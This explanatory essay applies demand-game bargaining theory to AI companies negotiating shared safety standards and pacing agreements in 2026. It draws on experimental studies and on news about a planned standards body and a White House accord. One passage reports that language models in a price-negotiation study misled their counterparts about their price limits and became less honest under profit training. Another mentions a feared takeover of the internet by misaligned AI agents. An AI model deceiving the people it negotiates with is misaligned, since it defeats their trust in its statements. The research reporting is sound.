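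When an ordinary demand game ends in breakdown, we can't tell whether a player guessed wrongly or preferred no deal to a small share. *From ultimatum to Nash bargaining* (Fischer, Güth and colleagues, 2006) uses a game in which the first player knows only the probability that the second player will see the first player's demand. If the second player sees it, they can accept or reject what is left. If not, they make their own demand. A breakdown after the second player has seen the demand must be a deliberate refusal.

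The chance that the first player's demand will be seen also changes what that player should ask for. Suppose A is certain that B will ask for half if B doesn't see A's demand, but will accept any share if B does. If A asks for half, it always gets half. If A asks for nearly the whole pie, it succeeds only when B sees the demand, so asking for that much is better only if B has more than a 50% chance of seeing it. The threshold is higher if B might reject a small share out of anger.

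People also exploit other players' beliefs about stubbornness. In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2008) tested Abreu and Gul's model in the laboratory by adding stubborn players. Ordinary subjects imitated them, as the model predicts.

In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) asked participants about their beliefs before and after ten rounds of bargaining. The game had alternating offers instead of simultaneous demands, and each participant faced either another person or an agent based on a GPT model. Participants offered more to people than to the AI agent. When the AI agent's earnings could benefit another person, participants became more willing to accept unfair offers from it, but didn't offer it significantly more. The researchers concluded that beliefs were not the main reason for this difference.

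This makes it harder to infer beliefs from demands alone. Someone who asks for 40% of a pie may expect the other person to demand a lot, or may want the other person to have more. Roth and Schoumaker paid people in lottery tickets, which controls for attitudes to risk but not for generosity.

### What does a bad starting belief cost?

In *Indirect Dynamic Negotiation in the Nash Demand Game*, Guy, Homolová and Gaj (2022) simulate players who learn about each other by playing repeatedly. Each player starts with a prior belief, which works like a set of observations made before the first round. The player then counts how often the opponent gives each response to each situation and action, and estimates the probability of a response as its share of the total count. The simulations compare uniform, rule-based and pre-trained priors.

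Players in this model are rewarded for their own profit and for how much of the pie they use between them. Guy and colleagues report that this helps players coordinate, so their demands are compatible more often and they earn more.

In a simplified version of the method, how much a wrong prior lowers a player's payoff depends on the prior's shape and weight. Suppose the pie is 10, demands are whole numbers from 1 to 9, and B always asks for 6. A only wants to maximise its expected payoff in the current round.

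| A's prior belief | Weight, in observations | Rounds lost before A asks for 4 |
|---|---|---|
| All nine demands equally likely | 9 | 1 |
| All nine demands equally likely | 90 | 3 |
| B always asks for 5 | 20 | 5 |

With the light uniform prior, A starts by asking for 5 because the expected payoff is 5 × 5/9 = 2.78, compared with 4 × 6/9 = 2.67 for asking for 4. After seeing B ask for 6 once, A thinks there is a 70% chance that B will ask for 6 or less. Asking for 4 is now worth 2.8 and asking for 5 only 2.5, so A switches to 4.

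A loses more with the third prior than with the second, even though the third has less weight. With a uniform belief, A already thinks B might ask for 6, so a little evidence is enough to change A's demand. If A starts out certain that B will ask for 5, it needs five observations to make 4 as good as 5, and it switches then only if it chooses the lower demand in a tie. If B always asked for 5, A would lose nothing with any of the three priors.

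### Language models playing against recorded human choices

In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested language models on a game called the Bargaining Table. Two players each assign several disks on a board to themselves or to the other player, without communicating. If they agree on who gets a disk, that player receives its value. If they disagree, both lose 20% of its value.

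Players get the same penalty when each assigns a disk to the other as when both claim it, because they disagree in both cases. Suppose a disk is worth 10, the penalty is 2, and A thinks B will give the disk up with probability q. A's expected payoff is 12q − 2 from claiming the disk and −2q from giving it up, so A should claim it if q is above 1/7. A should give it up only if it is at least 86% sure that B will claim it. An obvious rule, such as giving each disk to the nearest player, can make both players that sure of what the other will do.

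Researchers paired the models GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B with choices that university students had made in an earlier study. With a basic prompt, both models earned about 28.5 points on average. The students earned 32.0 when paired with the larger model, but only 18.8 with the smaller one. Telling the larger model to be greedy reduced its earnings to 27.3 and slightly reduced the students' earnings. More reasoning made little difference.

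The larger model did about as well as a simple cooperative strategy that gives each disk to the nearest player. This suggests the model found a division the students also considered natural. However, the students' choices were fixed in advance, so the experiment can't show how people would have reacted to the models over repeated games.

In other tests, the models only had to choose the same answer as each other. Models from the same family did this better than a mixed group, which supports the idea that similar AI systems can predict each other more easily, at least when they have no conflict of interest.

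### Extreme offers and hidden prices

In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues compared people with four language models in price negotiations. People adjusted their offers to the situation and to what they could infer about the other side. The models tended to start at one extreme of the range of prices both sides could accept, and aimed for fixed points regardless of which side had more bargaining power. The more capable models did not negotiate better than the others.

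In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B on sales of ten cheap goods, such as rice and soap. Two copies of the same model played a buyer with a maximum price and a seller with a minimum price. In each of up to six rounds, both sent a message and an offer at the same time. They traded if their offers were compatible, as in Chatterjee and Samuelson's sealed-bid game.

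Each model played 80 times under each of four conditions: both sides knew both price limits, only the seller knew both, only the buyer knew both, or each side knew only its own. The models reached a deal at least 97.5% of the time in every condition. But these trades were easier than those in the original sealed-bid game, because the buyer's limit was always above the seller's. For rice, the seller's minimum was between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's maximum was between $2.10 and $3.00, so both could always accept $2.10.

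When both sides knew both limits, the seller got between 43% and 50% of the gains. Theory predicts that a party with better information should get more, but the opposite happened:

| Model | Buyer's share when only the seller knew both limits | Seller's share when only the buyer knew both limits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66% | 62% |
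| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58% | 64% |

Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that language models on the informed side of a negotiation moved towards an extreme price proposed by the uninformed side. For example, a buyer who knows only that a seller might accept $1.20 for rice may start with a very low offer. A seller who knows that the buyer can pay $2.60 doesn't need to move far towards that offer, but the models often did.

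The informed models also tended to mislead their counterparts about their own limits, according to ratings by GPT-5.2. The uninformed models were slightly too trusting, but the misleading claims did not win the informed side a larger share. Further training to maximise profit made models better at bargaining and less honest. Training buyers and sellers together gave sellers an advantage but reduced total gains. Any deal in this game captures all the available gains, so lower total gains mean that more negotiations failed.

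### Comparing demands with the predictions

The two main human experiments allow a direct comparison between the three kinds of prediction. The figures are the $40 player's share of the tickets in Roth and Schoumaker's experiment, and player I's final demand in Binmore and colleagues' groups with the payoff marker:

| Group | Uniform belief | Focal belief | Equilibrium | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
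| 20–80 | 50 | 20 | Any split | 27.3 |
| 50–50 | 50 | 50 | Any split | 49.7 |
| Equal gains | 8.4 | 4.1 | 6.3 to 9.3 | 6.7 |
| Utilitarian | 8.4 | 9.9 | 6.3 to 9.3 | 8.5 |

A focal belief explains behavior best in Roth and Schoumaker's experiment, where equilibrium rules out almost no outcomes. It also explains why the $40 players would give way, as A did in the earlier calculation with one demand that stood out. In Binmore and colleagues' experiment, the focal beliefs predict the first real games fairly well, but equilibrium predicts the last ones better than the focal beliefs do.

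Uniform beliefs predict the final demands in the utilitarian groups well, but they poorly describe how people began. In the first two practice games, the median demands averaged about 6.0 for player I and 3.1 for player II, compared with the 8.4 and 2.9 that uniform beliefs predict. Player I asked for much less than predicted, and the two demands together left gains unclaimed. However, the screen already showed the robots' opening demands, so these players didn't start in complete ignorance.

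The language models' nearly even splits under full information don't favour any of the three explanations, since a uniform belief, a habit of splitting the difference and an equilibrium at the midpoint would all lead to the same price. We can learn more from the trials in which only one side was informed, because a model that expected its uninformed counterpart to give way could have held out for a better price.

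## What are AI developers negotiating, and does a demand game describe it?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are negotiating common safety standards for the most capable AI models. In September 2026 their leaders also endorsed a slower pace of development, without agreeing on how much slower. Each company has to guess what terms the others would accept, as in a demand game. But the companies can also talk, watch each other and try again, and a shared standard isn't something they divide among themselves.

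### The planned standards body

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google began talks on an AI standards body before the public heard of them. A working group from the three companies had met repeatedly since July, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026), a Hong Kong news item. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI said on 15 September it was working with the other two on the body. OpenAI executive Chris Lehane also discussed the talks publicly, according to Business Today.

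A participant has confirmed the talks, but the body's name, launch date and powers rest on anonymous sources. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) cites unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said the companies hoped to launch the body by early 2027, without government oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays that report and its tentative name for the body, but notes that her outlet hasn't verified them.

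According to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of the same report, the body would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, specify how labs should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and certify auditors. The working group hadn't decided whether the body should run tests itself, and didn't expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round of evaluations.

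This plan is closest to what Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed in July. He wanted an industry-funded body under federal oversight, like the one that regulates US brokers. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared his proposal with two others from that month. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a federal agency, like the US aviation regulator, that could block a model's release. OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted a US-led international forum that would certify countries and companies.

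The three companies are now building something like Hassabis's body without the federal oversight they had wanted, because a draft executive order stalled. Stan attributes this to a lack of support inside the Trump administration, while 李 mentions public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

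### Amodei's proposals and the White House Accord

On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
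3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its rivals did. Altman said OpenAI would do the same (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). The other responses were less specific. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), wrote that Amodei was right, and Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Musk also proposed that labs test one another's models before release (Fladgate, *AI Round-Up*, 2026). Zuckerberg argued that labs already had strong incentives to move at a safe pace.

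On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's Greg Brockman, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical newsletter, describes the accord's four layers of control: monitoring models during training and deployment, an internal verification team, an external auditor and a board committee. The one-page text set no deadlines or penalties and named no auditors.

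In December, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

| Developer | What it has said it would accept | What it has asked of others |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Embedded evaluators, even if rivals don't follow | Regulation of all US frontier companies, and an antitrust waiver |
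| OpenAI | Embedded evaluators, and joint work on standards without a waiver | A federal safety framework and an international forum that certifies companies |
| Google DeepMind | The direction of Amodei's plan, with details to be settled | A standards body whose voluntary reviews could become mandatory |
| SpaceXAI | Amodei's call for a slower pace | Labs testing one another's models |
| Meta | The controls in the Accord | No coordinated slowdown |

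The other four developers in the table also accepted the controls in the Accord. Much of the right-hand column is addressed to governments, which can change the rules for every company at once. In a demand game, the parties can make demands only of each other.

In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. He also reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and said the Accord advocated similar steps. But an external auditor needn't have an employee's access, so a company could comply with the Accord without matching Anthropic's commitment.

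### What can rivals tell each other?

US antitrust law limits agreements between competitors. Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal in themselves. For most others, courts weigh the benefits to competition against the harms.

In a coordinated pause, a lab would tell its competitors when a model failed a safety threshold, and they would all stop developing that type of model until they had dealt with the risk. Felstead thinks this could be the most useful safety measure available, but a court could see it as competitors agreeing to restrict output. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, raises the same concern about agreements to slow development.

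Existing exceptions don't fully solve the problem. A federal law on joint research requires courts to weigh the benefits of qualifying projects and can limit damages, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Another law exempts sharing information about cybersecurity threats, and Felstead suggests extending that approach to AI risks. Companies can also ask the Department of Justice to review a specific plan.

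Companies that fear an investigation may avoid a collaboration even if a court would allow it. When OpenAI and Anthropic ran a joint safety evaluation in 2025, they focused on models they had already released. Felstead suggests they may have avoided unreleased models because they feared regulators.

The companies disagree about whether they need an antitrust exemption. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, says Amodei asked for a waiver that would let rivals discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Altman and Lehane say companies can work together on safety without one. Both positions could be right, because agreeing on how to test a model carries less legal risk than agreeing on how long to delay it.

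Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the agencies that enforce antitrust law. According to Fladgate, he said he was "deeply suspicious" of the request. He warned that it could look like an attempt to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

These rules affect what each company can know about the others. Rivals can compare testing methods fairly openly, but directly discussing the longest delay each would accept is riskier, so they may have to infer it from public statements.

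### What would the pie, the demands and the fallback be?

The pie would be what the developers gain by agreeing on safety terms. A shared limit could reduce the risk of a catastrophe, and each company could slow down without losing ground to the others that signed. An agreement might also help them avoid harsher regulation. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms someone else sets.

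The terms would determine how the companies share this gain. A limit on capabilities could protect the current leader's position, while an expensive audit would burden a smaller company more. A developer's demand would be the value it places on the least favourable package of terms it would sign.

The fallback is harder to specify because it depends on what the companies do after the talks fail. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models a race between two players. The players' choices depend on how far apart they are, how much the winner gains, how costly it would be to lose control of AI, and how sure they are that the prize exists. Four situations can result:

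| Situation | What the players do |
|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause |
| Preemption | Both race |
| Trust | Both would prefer to pause, but each fears that the other won't |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the other races to catch up |

In the last situation, the company behind has a good fallback. Suppose an agreement is worth 100 in total, and both companies would get 20 if they raced. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. If everyone instead expects the leader to slow down even without a deal, the leader's fallback drops to 10 and the other company's rises to 40. The solution then gives the leader 35 and the company behind 65, so the leader's willingness to act safely alone has weakened its bargaining position.

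The trailing company may still want an agreement if it fears a catastrophe enough. According to the newspaper's account, Subversion ends when the trailing player comes to see a catastrophe as worse. In the example, that would lower the value of racing. If the trailing company's fallback fell from 40 to 20 while the leader's stayed at 10, the solution would give the leader 45 and the trailing company 55.

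The newspaper applies the preprint to the United States and China. The four situations come from a theoretical model, so they show how being behind could affect a developer's willingness to act safely, but they are not evidence of how any developer behaves.

Nash's full 1953 model, in which the parties open with threats, fits better here than a model with a fixed fallback. But developers have made few commitments about what they will do if talks fail. Berkowitz reports that David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did, they would show that their fallback isn't an all-out race.

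### One standard for everyone

Suppose two developers, A and B, are negotiating a mandatory delay of 0 to 12 months before each new model's release. A prefers longer delays and B prefers shorter ones, with a delay of t months worth t/12 to A and 1 − t/12 to B.

If A insists on at least 4 months and B on at most 6, they have demanded payoffs of 4/12 and 6/12. In Nash's game, the remaining 2/12 would go unclaimed. But the companies have to choose a single delay, and any delay divides the whole pie between them. At 5 months, A gets 5/12 and B gets 7/12. This is more like the sealed-bid trade, where the parties shared the gap between their offers.

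Breakdown is still possible. If A insists on at least 7 months and B on at most 5, no delay satisfies both.

Both companies can also miss out on gains when they would prefer a stricter standard. Suppose both would do best with a six-month delay that applied to everyone, but each thinks the other would refuse anything longer than three months. If both propose three, they end up with a deal that is worse for both. Neither has given anything up to the other, so this is a failure to coordinate rather than a loss in a dispute over shares.

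The Accord's weak terms could reflect what Meta, Nvidia or the government would accept, even if Anthropic and OpenAI knew each other's positions perfectly. AI Central says that the Accord requires less than any of its signatories had publicly demanded, but this overstates the agreement among them, since Zuckerberg and Huang had opposed new regulation. The White House also had a say in the terms.

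### Public positions and repeated talks

The developers stated their positions at different times. Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. on a Saturday, and Musk, Altman and Hassabis had all responded by 7 p.m. Altman could see Anthropic's commitment on evaluators before he matched it, so there was no risk that the two commitments would be incompatible.

The endorsements settled much less about pace. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear whether the companies agreed on what "slow" meant, and Miller describes the others as endorsing variations of the proposal. A company can support a slower pace in principle and still have a private limit on how much it would slow down.

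Anthropic's commitment to evaluators is also unlike a demand because it doesn't depend on an agreement. Amodei justifies acting alone by what he calls a "race to the top". By his own account, when job candidates told other companies that they chose Anthropic for some safety practice, those companies almost always became more interested in that practice. thezvi objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the strategy also encourages rivals to race towards more powerful AI.

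The talks have continued after several setbacks. When the executive order stalled, the three companies planned a private body. The Accord left out deadlines, but two months later its signatories agreed on some. A failed round therefore delays the companies but doesn't end the bargaining. The models in which parties can hold out for as long as they like fit these talks better than Nash's game does.

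Delay could still be dangerous. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the internet. If he is right, the companies have time for only a few more rounds. A company that expects slower progress in AI has more time to hold out for better terms.

### Agreements that some companies don't join

Unlike the parties in the three-party demand game, AI companies can reach an agreement even if some of them refuse to join. Three companies are planning the standards body, and six signed the Accord. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic but not Google or Meta, signed a declaration in November on independent testing, early warnings and shutting down systems when something goes wrong.

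A company that stays out of the agreement may still benefit from it. If its rivals slow down, it can catch up, and it also gains from any reduction in the risk of a catastrophe. It therefore has a reason to refuse terms that it would accept if its refusal ended the deal. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, which accuses Amodei of trying to protect established companies, notes that his answer is regulation that also covers companies that don't want to join.

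However, no US regulation would cover China. Amodei says American companies can't safely slow down by more than their lead over Chinese developers. Nobody knows exactly how large that lead is, so the companies are unsure which agreements are feasible. This resembles the uncertainty about the size of the pie in Nash's smoothing argument, but the companies might discover only after slowing down that they had gone too far.

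### Promises that may not be kept

In a demand game, parties with compatible demands always receive what they asked for, whereas a developer that signs a safety agreement receives only a promise. Suppose a deal is worth 50 to developer A if developer B keeps its word and 10 if B secretly keeps racing, and A's fallback is worth 30. A should sign only if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to comply.

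A therefore needs beliefs about both what B will agree to and whether B will comply. Embedded evaluators help A judge whether B is complying. Amodei calls them the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down. The White House Accord has no comparable way to enforce its terms.

A promise to limit recursive self-improvement would be hard to check, The New Indian Express argues, because a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks like any other from outside. It compares the problem to that of underground nuclear tests, which countries couldn't detect from a distance and which the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left out. Evaluators working inside a company could see more, but other developers would have to trust them. The American Conservative questions the evaluators' independence and says that Anthropic is paying one of them, Accenture, $1 billion over five years.

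### Where guesses about the other side still matter

Researchers, including DiGiovanni, have applied ideas from the demand game to bargaining between AI systems. The companies that build those systems face a similar bargaining problem when they make conditional offers.

An article in Lawfare quotes a leading developer as saying it expected to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. Suppose companies A and B both make this offer. Both keep their word if both slow down, but also if neither does, because then neither company's condition has been met.

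They also have to agree on what counts as slowing down. Suppose A will delay its next model only if B delays by at least six months, and B will delay by at most four. Both offers are sincere, but neither company delays. If A knew B's limit, it could decide whether four months was better than nothing. Since antitrust law discourages them from discussing their limits directly, A may have to choose its condition based on what it believes B would accept.

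## How would AI developers' beliefs about each other change the safety terms they reach?

A developer that expects its rival to accept strict limits has reason to offer less restraint itself. If both developers think this way, they may offer too little to reach an agreement. If each expects the other to resist strict limits, both may offer more restraint than the agreement needs.

### An illustration with invented numbers

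Suppose developers A and B must together bear 100 units of restraint for an agreement to work. One unit might be a few days' delay to a new model. Each developer gets 100 points from an agreement, minus one for every unit of restraint it bears. Without seeing the other's offer, each writes down how much restraint it will bear. If the offers add up to at least 100, each developer bears what it offered. Otherwise there is no deal and both get zero. These numbers are invented for illustration.

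A developer that offers 40 is asking to keep 60. The offers reach 100 whenever the two amounts the developers ask to keep add up to 100 or less, so this is a demand game with a pie of 100. With the power beliefs from earlier sections, the results are:

| What each expects of the other | Each offers | Total | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any demand equally likely (h = 1) | 50 | 100 | Agreement, and each gains 50 |
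| A hard bargainer (h = 2) | 67 | 133 | Agreement, and each gains 33 |
| A soft bargainer (h = 1/2) | 33 | 67 | No agreement |

In the second row, the developers bear 33 more units than they need to. This is a loss to them, but the public may benefit if the extra restraint makes AI safer. In the third row, the public and the developers both lose.

Now suppose both have uniform beliefs, but A can keep 20 without a deal, perhaps because it has a lead in the race. If B knows this, A offers 40 and B offers 60, which is exactly enough. If B instead assumes that A's fallback is zero, B offers only 50, the total is 90, and the talks fail, leaving A with 20 and B with nothing. The opposite mistake does less harm. If B thinks A can keep 20 but A's fallback is zero, A offers 50 and B offers 60, so they reach a deal and bear only 10 units more than needed.

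B doesn't have to be sure about A's fallback to avoid failure. Suppose B has worked out that A will offer it 40 if A has the fallback and 50 if it doesn't. If B offers A 60, it is certain to gain 40. If B offers 50, it gains 50 when A has no fallback and nothing when A has one. B should therefore offer 60 if it thinks A is more than 20% likely to have a fallback.

### Does trust make agreement easier?

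*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, by three OpenAI researchers (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), is an early account of how beliefs affect safety cooperation between developers. It considers two companies that can each develop AI responsibly or cut corners, and defines trust as the probability a company assigns to the other acting responsibly.

Suppose each of two companies gets 10 if both are careful, 4 if neither is, 8 if only the other is careful and 0 if only it is. If a company believes the other will be careful with probability p, its expected payoff is 10p from being careful and 8p + 4(1 − p) from cutting corners, so it should be careful if p is above 2/3. If a penalty lowers the payoff from exploiting a careful rival from 8 to 6, the threshold falls to 1/2. Besides trust and a smaller reward for exploiting others, Askell and colleagues list three things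 that encourage cooperation: larger gains when both cooperate, smaller losses for a company that cooperates alone, and larger losses when neither cooperates.

In the restraint example, however, a developer that expects a generous offer gives less, because each unit of restraint that A expects from B is one A may not have to bear itself. Askell and colleagues mention this exception in a footnote about "anti-coordination" games, in which trusting the other side more reduces the incentive to cooperate.

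Developers also have to trust each other to keep a deal. Suppose A thinks there is an 80% chance that B will keep its word, and that A's own restraint will gain it nothing if B doesn't. Before subtracting the burden of that restraint, the agreement is then worth 80 to A on average instead of 100. If A considers every possible offer from B equally likely, it offers 40 instead of 50. If B has the same doubts and also offers 40, the total is 80, short of the 100 needed, and the deal fails. If both expect the other to bargain hard, each offers 53 and they reach a deal despite these doubts.

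A developer therefore offers more when it is confident that a rival will keep its promises, but less when it is confident that the rival will make generous ones. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), which summarises the paper, recommends building trust by being open about spending on safety, publicly committing to high standards and working together on safety benchmarks. These steps could affect both beliefs.

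### Publishing one's terms

The effect of publishing terms depends on whether a developer announces a minimum, a maximum or an exact figure. Suppose B believes A's announcement and treats all the offers that A has not ruled out as equally likely:

| A announces that it will bear | B offers |
|---|---|
| Nothing announced | 50 |
| Exactly 50 | 50 |
| At least 60 | 40 |
| At most 50 | 75 |
| Exactly 33 | 67 |

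A minimum of up to 50 doesn't change B's offer. With a higher minimum, B can offer less and still be sure of a deal. A maximum makes B offer more, so both developers have a reason to announce a low maximum. If both say they will bear no more than 33, they can't reach a deal.

Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, raise a similar concern about AI systems that can inspect each other's decision procedures. Transparency might make aggressive commitments more credible, and so more attractive. In the restraint example, A's announcement can work even if B doubts it. If A says it will offer 33, B can offer 67 and be sure of gaining 33. B should risk offering 50 only if it thinks the chance that A is bluffing and will really offer 50 is more than two-thirds.

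Developers' written proposals may also omit what a rival most needs to know. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic gave members of Congress a draft law that would let the government seek a court order against a model's release or use. The government could seek an order only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of a disaster that would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A rival that read the draft would learn what regulation Anthropic supports, but not how long Anthropic would delay its own models under a voluntary agreement.

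### A common draft text

A common draft could help by giving each developer a specific offer to expect from the others.

Suppose a draft asks A and B to bear 50 units each. If B expects A to be a soft bargainer, it would offer 33 without the draft. With the draft, it should offer 50 as soon as it thinks there is more than a 6% chance that A will offer exactly what the draft says. The threshold is low because offering 50 instead of 33 only slightly lowers B's expected payoff under its original belief. If B expects A to be a hard bargainer, its offer falls gradually from 67 to 50 as its estimate of that chance rises from zero to 20%. A draft can therefore lead to an efficient deal even if each developer thinks the other will probably ignore it.

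This works only if the draft is precise. If the draft only leads each developer to expect the other to offer about 50, with a standard deviation of 5, both offer 58 to be safe.

A developer that drafts the terms can also choose ones that favour itself. If A's draft has A bearing 40 and B bearing 60, B's draft reverses the shares, and each developer follows its own draft, together they bear only 80 of the intended 100. Baker Botts notes that Anthropic's bill is one of several competing proposals in Congress. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, has warned that calls for stricter safety could let the leading labs protect their lead by writing the rules for everyone else, according to InfoCom's Greek news report *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). 李 reports a similar worry that the planned standards body could make it hard for developers of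 open models to take part in setting standards.

### Promises to match a rival

If A credibly promises to restrain itself as much as B does, B knows that A will accept an offer of 50 and reject anything lower. B therefore offers 50, whatever it previously believed about A.

At least one developer still has to name a figure, because two developers that only promise to match each other can keep those promises by doing nothing.

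Matching also works badly when restraint hurts one developer more than the other. Suppose each unit of restraint lowers A's payoff by one point and B's by two. If both bear 50 units, B loses 100 points, the agreement's full value to it. The Nash solution, which a promise of equal restraint rules out, would have A bear 75 units and B bear 25, leaving A with a gain of 25 points and B with 50.

It may also be hard to judge whether a promise's condition has been met. Askell and colleagues quote OpenAI's commitment to stop competing with, and start assisting, a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. A rival can't easily tell whether OpenAI would consider it safety-conscious, or when OpenAI would decide it was close enough.

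### Sharing information under an antitrust exemption

*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, September 2026) reports an attempt to give AI companies more legal freedom to cooperate. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, relaying a Bloomberg report, describes a narrow proposal by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff that would let companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data.

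Sharing evidence about AI's dangers could help developers A and B reach a deal, even though it would not tell A how much restraint B would accept. Suppose each developer expects the other to be a soft bargainer, so each offers 33 and the talks fail. They then exchange evidence that AI is more dangerous than they thought, which raises the value of an agreement from 100 to 150 for each. If neither changes its belief about the other's offer, both now offer 50 and reach a deal.

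The gain shrinks if each developer expects the evidence to make the other more generous. For example, if A becomes sure B will now offer 60, A's best offer is 40. If B thinks the same about A, both offer 40 and the talks fail again.

Developers could also tell each other their fallbacks, but they would have a reason to exaggerate. If A would get nothing without a deal but convinces B that it would keep 20, B offers 60 and A needs to offer only 40. B should therefore want evidence of A's fallback that it can check.

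It's unclear how much a legal change would add. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, already has an information-sharing arrangement, although few details are public (Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). Miller argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests, but Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, favour a bill to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on security risks.

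Sharing threat information is also different from agreeing to slow down. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities need special legal protection. An exemption limited to sharing threat information might not let developers discuss the longest delay they would accept.

### A mediator

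A mediator could collect both offers in private and return any excess. If A and B each offer 67, for instance, the mediator can tell each to bear 50. Since A no longer bears everything it offers, it can afford to offer more:

| What each expects of the other | Offer without a mediator | Offer with a mediator | Each bears with a mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A soft bargainer (h = 1/2) | 33 | 50 | 50 |
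| Any demand equally likely (h = 1) | 50 | 67 | 50 |
| A hard bargainer (h = 2) | 67 | 80 | 50 |

This rule turns the failure in the first row into an efficient deal and removes the wasted restraint in the last row. But the table holds the developers' beliefs fixed. If A realises that the mediator makes B more generous, A may offer less. And if the developers are even more optimistic about each other, with h = 1/3, each offers 40 and the talks still fail.

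The developers would have to trust the mediator with their limits. In DiGiovanni's model of AI bargaining, AI systems can learn about each other's commitments through a server they all trust. Companies would need a person or organisation to do this, and regulators might still object if the mediator helped rivals agree on a common delay.

A standards body could also check whether developers keep their promises. Askell and colleagues compare two US examples of industry self-regulation, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations and the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. They say experts generally consider the nuclear body more successful, perhaps because a government regulator can monitor its programme and impose meaningful sanctions. The planned AI standards body would have no such regulator, so rivals may have less reason to trust its findings.

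### Staged agreements

Developers could limit the loss from a bad guess by negotiating in stages. Suppose A and B divide the 100 units into ten stages of 10, each worth a tenth of the full agreement. If each expects the other to bargain softly, each offers about 3.3 units in the first stage. They lose only that stage, and each learns that the other offered less than expected.

If both then correct their offers at the same time, they may overshoot, as in the earlier cycle of repeated demands. They could avoid this by taking turns to adjust, so that neither always concedes.

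Agreeing in stages also gives developers time to see whether others keep their word. CNA reports that the companies in the White House Accord aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. A developer could use the results to decide how much restraint to offer in later talks.

However, early stages may have no benefit if restraint reduces the risk only once all 100 units are in place. Developers may also run out of time. Askell and colleagues note that repeated interactions usually make cooperation easier, but that very rapid AI progress could make the situation more like a game companies play only once.

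### Safe Pareto improvements

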